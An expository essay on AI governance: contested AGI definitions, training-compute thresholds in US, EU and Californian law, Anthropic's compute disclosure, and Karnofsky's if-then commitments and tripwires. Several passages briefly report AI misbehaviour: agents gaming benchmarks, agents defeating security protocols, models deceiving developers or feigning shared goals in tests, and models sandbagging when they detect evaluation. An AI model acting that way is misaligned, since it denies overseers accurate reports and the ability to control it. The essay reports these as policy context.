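Bach's definition gives a clear answer only because it counts training. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Readers who accept all of ARC Prize's numbers can still disagree about whether Astra learns new tasks at least as efficiently as people do. It does if they count only what happens during the test, but it is far less efficient if they also count the text it was trained on.

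The premise about memory is similar. Developers can give a model a very long input, or let it search its own files, so that it appears to remember earlier work. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard these as workarounds that hide a missing ability. An employer might not care whether last month's decision is stored in the model's weights if the assistant reliably finds it in a file, at least until the files become too long or disorganised to search.

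If Astra scored 100% on every existing benchmark, the first verdict would still be yes and the second would still be no, since neither depends on the scores. The other two might change, but only after people agreed on whether files count as memory and which jobs count as work. Once they agree, more testing can resolve that part of the dispute.

Aguilera Briones carried out a larger exercise of this kind, using sources from 2024 and 2025, to examine the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance could support the claim. Three other families of definition, based on levels of capability, psychological testing and the efficiency of learning, did not support it. Economic definitions could not settle the claim without evidence that AI was replacing labour, and a sixth position rejected a yes-or-no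 verdict. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another assessor might place some of them differently. But the verdicts on Astra are just as divided, even though it is a far stronger model than those in that exercise.

### Whether AGI can work as a trigger

Aguilera Briones considers it unsurprising that the dispute persists. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as those of politics and art. Competent people dispute the proper use of these concepts without end because the words evaluate as well as describe. "Intelligence" is much like these concepts. When Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued over whether it counted. If the disagreement is partly about values, more evidence may not end it.

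Aguilera Briones concludes that public bodies should ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. These are good questions to ask of the Astra claim. Brockman and Huang had a commercial interest in whether Astra counted as AGI, and no outsider had the authority to certify that it did. But the argument does not show that the term "AGI" is useless in a rule. Legislatures routinely define disputed words for a particular purpose. People who disagree about when a child becomes an adult can still apply a voting age of 18, because applying it does not require them to settle that question.

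A more optimistic position holds that vague terms become measurable once people agree on their components. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) applies this approach to "AI agent", a similarly vague term, by dividing it into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. It collects existing measures for each dimension, so two researchers who disagree about whether a system is an agent can still agree on how well it navigates a website. Hendrycks and his co-authors do much the same for AGI with their ten domains.

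Choosing the components still involves value judgements, but it makes them explicit, so people can contest them before a result is at stake. However, Lassiter and Bent report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores, and that existing evaluations seldom detect or penalise this. For an overseer, the greatest advantage of components is that their scores needn't be added up. A regulator worried about cyberattacks can set a threshold for hacking ability alone and ignore the model's score for auditory processing.

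The most practical objection is that AGI is the wrong trigger for safety measures, because dangerous abilities can arrive first. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten-domain test, well short of AGI, while several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. A rule that took effect only at AGI would have missed that risk. It could also raise a false alarm over a model that was competent at everything but not dangerous in any particular area.

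Narrow thresholds catch only the dangers that someone thought to list, so they can miss risks that come from a combination of abilities. A system that could plan for months, earn money and copy itself to new computers might be hard to stop even if each skill looked tolerable on its own. A broad measure of generality would be a poor replacement for specific tests, but it would be a reasonable backup because it could prompt a wider review in such cases.

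How governments define AGI affects what they prepare for, as well as when they act. In exercises run by RAND, the advice changed with the definition of AGI. Officials who define AGI by its effect on employment would plan for lost jobs and tax revenue, while those who define it by the ability to do scientific research would be more concerned with securing laboratories and model weights. Two departments could therefore both have plans for AGI that prepare for different events.

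### The US government's new name for AI

On 29 September, the same month as the Astra launch, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly the week before, saying that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The published document also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including Brockman and Huang.

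The order did not find that superintelligence existed. It left existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants unchanged, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It also kept the legal definition of AI from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people.

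But "super intelligence" was already a technical term, as Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'*. Researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability, so it now describes both a hypothetical system and software that people have used for decades. A future law that restricted "super intelligence" without defining it could be read as covering either one. Wiley also warns that federal terminology may diverge from the wording of state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

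The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the definition of AI in the statute. Wiley expected the draft to reflect a speech Kratsios had given to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he promoted American technology and opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. The deadline was 28 November. News outlets had not reported a submission by 5 December, though Kratsios could have delivered a draft without announcing it. Until Congress adopts a new definition, the term US agencies use does not distinguish Astra from a spam filter, so a law aimed at the most capable models has to identify them by some other measure.

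## Laws triggered by training compute

Legislators have usually chosen to measure training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. They use it as a proxy for capability, because developers have generally made models more capable by training them with more compute. Engineers who disagree about whether a system is AGI can still agree on roughly how many operations its training took.

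*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues in detail for using training compute as a legal trigger. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they can estimate the total compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the figure using records of which chips ran and for how long. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups without the law having to list them.

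### Counting the operations

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the network does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), the parameters being mostly the weights. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

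*Scaling laws as governance clocks*, an essay on using such formulas for early warning, gives the figures for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training took about 3.2 × 10^23 operations. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American thresholds of 10^26.

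An inspector who knows nothing about the model can estimate its training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% of that is a reasonable estimate of what a developer achieves in practice. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips, and 10^25 takes about 3,200.

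Both methods are approximate. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. Reinforcement learning adds operations that the rule of thumb leaves out. Chips also work faster with less precise numbers, but the laws count all operations equally, regardless of precision.

### Three rules

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), which President Biden issued in October, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception. The Commerce Department was to turn this definition into technical conditions. Until it did, the order used training compute as a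 stand-in, and its duties covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences.

Companies had to tell the government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and what red teaming had found. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster had to report its location and power. No company had to pass a test or delay a release. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

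The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets basic duties, mostly documentation, for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests. The Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

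Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can impose large fines and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It is less clear whether it will use these powers against an American company. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. The paper surveys economies that host none of these developers, and among them only the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they build.

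California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned from outside experts. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. They see the law mainly as a way to generate evidence for later policy.

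SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any company that has trained one, or has started to, must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model.

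The larger companies' plans must also address the risks of using frontier models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. About every three months, these companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may learn of a dangerous internal model without the public finding out.

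| | US order (2023) | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for mainly biological data | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main demand | Report to the government | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Internal deployment | Reports were due whether or not the company released the model | No separate duty; the Act applies to models placed on the EU market | Larger companies assess and report the risks |
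| Enforcer | Commerce Department | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general |
| Penalty | None in the order itself, which relied on the Defense Production Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Late 2026 | Revoked | In force, with enforcement powers since August | In force; governor has proposed stronger rules |

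For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum European fine is €300 million, while the maximum Californian fine for a single violation is a small fraction of that. The Californian fine alone would probably not persuade a company to delay a profitable release, though the publicity might.

SB 53's approach has spread to other states despite the law's limited penalties. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws that also rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. California is already considering stronger measures. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited apparent attempts to use AI to create biological weapons, as well as AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security protocols.

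The review's recommendations came out on 18 November. The proposals would have the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

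### Duties on a company and duties on a model

A law can use a compute threshold to identify either models or companies that need attention, and the choice affects what the law misses. The European duties depend on the model. A start-up with no revenue has to evaluate a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, while a rich company has no duties under the stricter tier for a model trained with 5 × 10^24, unless the Commission designates the model.

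SB 53 sets thresholds for both a company's revenue and a model's training compute, and its full duties apply only where both are exceeded. A small company that trained an extremely capable model above the compute threshold would have to publish basic information and report incidents, but it would not need a safety plan. A very large company whose models all stayed below 10^26 operations would have no duties under the law.

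The hardest case is a company that trains one model above the compute threshold and then a better one below it. The company remains a frontier developer under SB 53 because it has trained a frontier model. But the newer model is not a frontier model, so the company need not publish a risk assessment for it or report on its internal use, although the law would still cover the older, weaker model.

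The 2023 order partly addressed this by separately requiring owners to report large computing clusters, whatever they trained on them. Such a report can reveal that a company has the means to build a powerful system, but not what it has built.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Better data, network designs and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The paper places models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

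If that rate holds, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / 6^*t* operations in *t* years. A model that needed 10^26 operations would need 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. It would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 once 6^*t* reached 10, after about 15 months, which is as long as a legislature can easily take to pass a bill.

The calculation assumes a steady rate of improvement, but the rate is uncertain. With a threefold improvement each year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 would take 25 months, and with a tenfold improvement it would take 12. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index reflects larger training runs as well as better methods, so this doesn't show that efficiency improved faster,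 but it is a reason to doubt any assumption of a constant rate.

The calculation also assumes that progress on benchmarks carries over to the dangerous abilities a law targets, that methods developed for large models work in small ones, and that those methods spread beyond the company that found them. The last assumption is weakest in the short run, because companies guard their methods. All three matter more in longer projections. Three years of sixfold annual gains would reduce the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations to 4.6 × 10^23, less than one and a half times what GPT-3 used, but it would be rash to base a law on that figure.

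A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. Epoch AI concluded from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

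Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. The right choice depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to catch any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because that ability is just as dangerous once a hundred companies have it. If regulators want to study the newest abilities before they spread, the threshold should rise with the frontier. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a manageable 14 to 16 models a year. But as the largest run grew, this threshold would exempt increasingly capable models from oversight.

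### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, the argument about efficiency rested largely on outside estimates. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited algorithmic progress and added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's summary of his view in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of capability.

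Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification on social media. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so the figure can be compared directly with the law's threshold. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of its Opus model used less.

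If Nesov is right, Anthropic is the hardest case described above. One model over the threshold makes it a frontier developer, but those versions of Opus would not be frontier models under California law. Anthropic could still publish safety reports on them, as it has generally done for its models, but SB 53 would not penalise it for stopping. If Nesov is wrong and no Claude model has passed 10^26, the law's duties would not apply to the company.

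The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 probably still covers many of these models. It is unclear how many, because Kaplan wrote that "in many cases they used considerably less" than 10^26, and a model that used less than 10^25 would be covered only if the Commission designated it.

The disclosure also conflicts with the usual view of who is at the frontier. Schwab and colleagues used California's 10^26 threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. They left out France and Canada because outside estimates put models from Mistral and Cohere, those countries' best-known AI companies, below the threshold. Most of Anthropic's releases in 2026 are also below it.

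A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would treat models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that it would eventually cover start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported. Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that most of the year's Claude models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Sacks may still be right that compliance would burden small companies, but 10^25 is much closer to the frontier than he suggested.

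Outsiders had been overestimating Anthropic's training compute, even though one attraction of compute as a measure was that outsiders could check it. A regulator would need access to the company's own records of chips and running time. backslashN also sees a problem for treaties that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster may be enough to train a dangerous model.

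### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger. Tests of each model should then determine what precautions it needs. On this view, the 2023 order and the European presumption were sensible designs, because they used a compute threshold to start an inquiry rather than to decide its outcome.

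Legislators can set a compute threshold low when crossing it triggers only a report or a round of tests, because false alarms then do little harm. SB 53 mostly requires documents, so its threshold of 10^26 operations looks high.

Legislators can also plan for a threshold to go out of date. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can block it. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to revise the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. If efficiency does improve sixfold a year, even a threshold revised every year would fall well behind between revisions.

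Other criteria can cover some of what a compute threshold misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* judged compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but advised combining it with other measures for most purposes. The 2023 order did this for one danger by setting a lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data. A revenue test like California's would address Sacks's concern about start-ups, but a small company with a dangerous model would have lighter duties. The EU's power to designate models is the most flexible of these additions, because the Commission can respond to what a model can do or how many people use it.

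But a model below the threshold will be designated only if someone notices that it warrants it. The stricter European tier doesn't require such a model to be evaluated, so the evidence that would justify designating it may never exist, particularly if the company uses it only internally. One remedy would be to use compute to identify companies, then require tests of all their most capable models, however little compute each one took. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total supply may remain a useful signal even after the compute used to train a single model no longer is. This would bring the Claude models trained with less compute back under oversight, but it wouldn't cover a newcomer that matched them with a few thousand chips.

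## If-then commitments that tie safeguards to capabilities

An overseer can test what a model can do instead of counting the operations used to train it. Holden Karnofsky (2024) named this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Because the commitment depends on a specific capability, nobody has to decide whether the model is AGI.

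Karnofsky thought if-then commitments would appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away are agreeing to little more than regular tests. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly argues that such commitments settle who acts and how without predicting when. It rightly calls this only a partial escape from prediction, since someone still has to foresee which capabilities will be dangerous.

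Karnofsky helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea in 2023 and wrote the paper as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment. He is married to Anthropic's president, disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

### From threat to tripwire to safeguard

His main example is a model that could help users make a biological weapon, which few people know how to do. He cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. If a model could answer questions and diagnose problems from photographs as well as one of these people, every user would have an expert adviser.

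The tripwire specifies the level of ability at which a model poses this threat. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that attacker a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The developer then needs two safeguards: it must offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and it must store the weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. The first is hard to achieve. Bengio and colleagues describe a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on the rules of leading models. A developer that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the model or even keep a copy. Nobody can provide them for an open-weight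 model, so the commitment would effectively ban publishing the weights. Karnofsky leaves open whether that would be worthwhile, given how useful open models are.

The duty to delay makes the safeguards urgent. A company that expects to cross the tripwire in two years knows that it will have to stop unless it has hired security staff and made its models' refusals reliable by then.

Finding out whether a model has crossed the tripwire is harder. In the ideal experiment, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Since nobody can run that experiment, Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Novices could attempt an equally difficult laboratory task with a harmless pathogen, although this is slow and expensive. Researchers could also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by text message. Testers could then use the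 transcripts to identify the hardest steps and turn them into quick questions for real models. If the novices failed even with the expert's help, that would be evidence against the threat itself.

The cheapest tests, and the most common when Karnofsky was writing, are questions about chemistry and biology. Answering them is much easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that fails is probably safe in this respect. Passing doesn't establish whether a model is dangerous, so as models improve and begin to pass, developers have to turn to the more expensive tests for reassurance.

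Testers may also miss an ability that better prompts, extra training or additional tools would have brought out, or mistake a memorised answer for a real skill.

### What makes a good tripwire

By late 2024 most proposed tripwires came from AI companies, which had published little explanation of how they chose them. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, offered five criteria:

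- **Threat.** There is a plausible route from the capability to harm, beyond the risks society already faces.
- **Difficulty.** The safeguards may be costly or slow to build. If they are quick and cheap, developers should simply install them now.
- **Damage.** Without the safeguards, there is a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
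- **Testability.** The description is specific enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could run in practice.
- **Timing.** The capability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many familiar worries. For example, a model that was very good at fraud might not meet it, because banks could improve their detection after the first incidents, before losses became catastrophic.

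Limit evals are for when easier tests stop being informative. A model that passes one might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test remains that could show this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act accordingly. Company policies have often been too vague to support this approach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's thresholds had a precise numerical definition, with no indication of how the company would measure it.

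Karnofsky proposed six tripwires, each with a suggestion for testing it.

| Capability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt an equally hard but harmless laboratory task |
| Raising several modestly funded state weapons programmes to the level of a top team of experts in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally require top experts |
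| Raising a modestly funded state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Mid-level specialists try to break into organisations that have agreed to it |
| Finding or exploiting valuable new software flaws dramatically faster | Researchers use the model, and testers measure how many more flaws they find |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically cheaper | Randomised trials compare the cost of changing a vote with that of ordinary campaigning |
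| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up compared with 2022–2024 | The model attempts the real work of AI researchers, and developers watch for faster progress |

The case for the first tripwire is the strongest, since COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars and an engineered pathogen could be worse. Karnofsky considered the two cyber tripwires less certain. NotPetya, one of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, cost an estimated $10 billion in 2017, which only just reaches his lower figure. Models that help attackers might also help defenders at least as much.

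### How early the warning has to come

Karnofsky recommends a buffer between the warning threshold and the dangerous level, so that the developer begins to respond when tests suggest the capability is near. The size of the buffer depends on how fast models improve, how often the developer tests them, how long the safeguards take to install and how much the tests understate a model's ability.

Suppose, for illustration, that testers score a dangerous ability on a scale where 80 is the danger level. Scores rise by 4 points a month, the developer tests every 3 months, the tests understate ability by 5 points, and safeguards take 2 months to install. At worst, the model reaches the warning threshold just after a test. It then gains 12 points before the next test and 8 more while engineers install the safeguards, on top of the 5 points the tests missed.

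buffer = monthly gain × (months between tests + months to install) + test error

buffer = 4 × (3 + 2) + 5 = 25 points

The warning threshold must therefore be no higher than 55. If progress doubles to 8 points a month, the buffer grows to 8 × (3 + 2) + 5 = 45 points, and the threshold falls to 35. If the developer kept the threshold at 55, its model could reach the danger level after two and a half months, about two weeks before the next test and two and a half months before the safeguards were ready.

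Saving time allows a smaller buffer. At the original rate of progress, either testing every month or having the safeguards ready in advance would reduce it from 25 points to 17. A developer could get the same reduction by promising to stop improving the model as soon as it crosses the warning threshold, which is one practical use of the duty to delay.

A buffer large enough to put the threshold at 35 will cause false alarms about models that are far from dangerous. If the calculation puts the threshold below the scores of models already in use, there is no point in waiting for a warning, and work on the safeguards should begin at once.

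Anthropic's first policy used similar reasoning but tracked training compute, adjusted for better methods, instead of a test score. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, the company planned to test after every fourfold increase in this adjusted compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that training could continue safely during the tests.

The formula assumes steady progress and a known test error. The second is more worrying, because a model that detects a test might score far more than 5 points below its real ability, and more frequent testing would not reveal the gap.

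A milder response at the lower threshold can limit the harm from false alarms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends this for a government-led project, with a significant gap between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause in development.

### Weighing the cost of acting

Testers will often be unsure whether a model is dangerous, and somebody then has to decide whether to pay for safeguards anyway. In principle, Karnofsky writes, safeguards should reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, and the cost should include any delay to beneficial uses of AI. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting and *H* the harm that acting would avoid if it is. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, which gives the rule:

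act when *p* > *C* / *H*

The formula for false alarms and misses in the first section counted the burden of acting on a false alarm but not on a true one. Under an if-then commitment, the developer bears that burden in both cases.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the harm is $100 billion. Safeguards that cost $1 billion and would prevent all of it are worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1%. A delay that costs $20 billion and would also prevent all of it is worthwhile if the probability is above 20%. If either measure would prevent only half the harm, the required probability doubles.

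The rule is much less useful when people disagree about *p*. If one adviser puts the probability at 0.1% and another at 5%, both will support any fully effective measure that costs less than $100 million and reject any that costs more than $5 billion. Between those figures, only the adviser with the higher estimate will support the measure, and many of the measures worth arguing about may fall in that range.

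The risk of catastrophe from future models is hard to estimate statistically, because there is no data on models that do not exist yet. More testing may not settle the question either. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its newest model was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He calls this situation a "grey zone" and expects companies to stay in it for a long time.

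The rule also hides a conflict of interest. The developer pays most of the cost of delaying a product, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore require a much higher probability of catastrophe before it acts than a government would.

These disagreements remain even when people write a tripwire in advance, since a figure such as "more than 10%" reflects a judgement about acceptable risk. But they can argue about that judgement before a company has a particular model to sell.

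### A survey of experts

The first survey on thresholds for advanced AI found broad support for the general design and much less agreement about delay. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by an Oxford University research group, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 to 2, the scale used in the 2023 survey of AGI safety practices. They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI policy experts and 111 AI researchers outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 took part, including Karnofsky, though many skipped some questions. A separate public consultation with open-ended questions drew 45 participants.

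Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence where thresholds are set (1.54). They strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), were less opposed to governments doing so alone (−0.42), and preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people (1.08).

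Respondents also supported if-then commitments, agreeing that a company whose model crosses a capability threshold should add safeguards (1.23) and notify an independent public body (1.16). Support for notification was much weaker in the private sector (0.50) than elsewhere (1.33). But respondents also agreed that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that nobody has published a single, universally accepted set of thresholds for cyberattacks.

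The duty to delay was more contentious. Respondents moderately supported pausing when a company cannot provide adequate safeguards (0.83). Support was weaker for the broader idea of using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.50). Only one statement, on whether to have compute thresholds at all, divided respondents more. Support for a pause was much stronger when a model crossed a "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27).

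The survey is also relevant to the decision rule. Respondents agreed that there are no reliable methods for estimating risk (1.23). But when asked whether this was a reason to avoid strict rules, such as a ban on releasing any model above a given level of risk, they gave an average answer of 0.00. They were much more comfortable allowing for uncertainty, for instance by adding safety margins (1.38), as the buffer does.

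Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool, so their questions may have implied that they were. Some participants doubted that thresholds were suitable. The sample also leaned towards people already involved in AI policy, and the answers predate the first serious tests of company commitments.

### Missing tripwires and moved ones

Tripwires cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, and Karnofsky concedes that the most important risks may be ones nobody has yet considered. He replies that different threats often call for the same safeguards, so a company that secures its model weights because of bioweapons also protects them against misuse it did not foresee. His tripwire for automated AI research could also serve as an early sign of broader abilities. He does not think if-then commitments suit harms that build up through many small incidents,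 where it may be better to notice the trend and react.

Governments can cover part of the remaining gap by preparing to respond to emergencies whatever their cause. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* points to the UK's National Capabilities Assessment, which tests how well the government as a whole could respond, as a supplement to ranking threats by likelihood and impact. But it adds that no existing resource systematically matches a wide range of AI scenarios to the capabilities needed to respond to them.

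Even a well-chosen tripwire offers little protection if the developer can move it. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's policy once included a commitment to pause. Anthropic abandoned that commitment in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a breach of trust. Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, replies that the first version of most policies is bad and that companies should be free to correct their mistakes. He also argues that the threat of a pause was distorting Anthropic's judgement. He felt enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls.

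It is unclear what the original wording promised. Karnofsky had always allowed for escape clauses that would let a company continue if a less careful rival was close to overtaking it. But a commenter on his 2026 post thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others do not".

Karnofsky's reply is a good reason to make thresholds revisable, but the pressure he describes is an argument for letting someone other than the company under test revise them. He wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low, and he hoped that regulators could begin turning proven practices into law in about two years. By February 2026, he thought no government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

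Another objection concerns commitments that companies never made. A list of tripwires drawn up in 2020 might well have included an AI deceiving its developers or pretending to share their goals, and models have since done both in tests. Some critics conclude that companies should behave as though they had made those commitments, and should pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed. They add that companies should act when a model might be dangerous, even if it hasn't clearly crossed every line.

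One reply is that most of these imagined tripwires would fail Karnofsky's criteria. For example, a weak model can deceive a tester without being able to do $10 billion of damage. It is also easy in hindsight to remember the milestones that models have passed and forget those they have not. A pause with no fixed end could be extremely expensive, so under the decision rule it would be justified only if the probability of danger were high.

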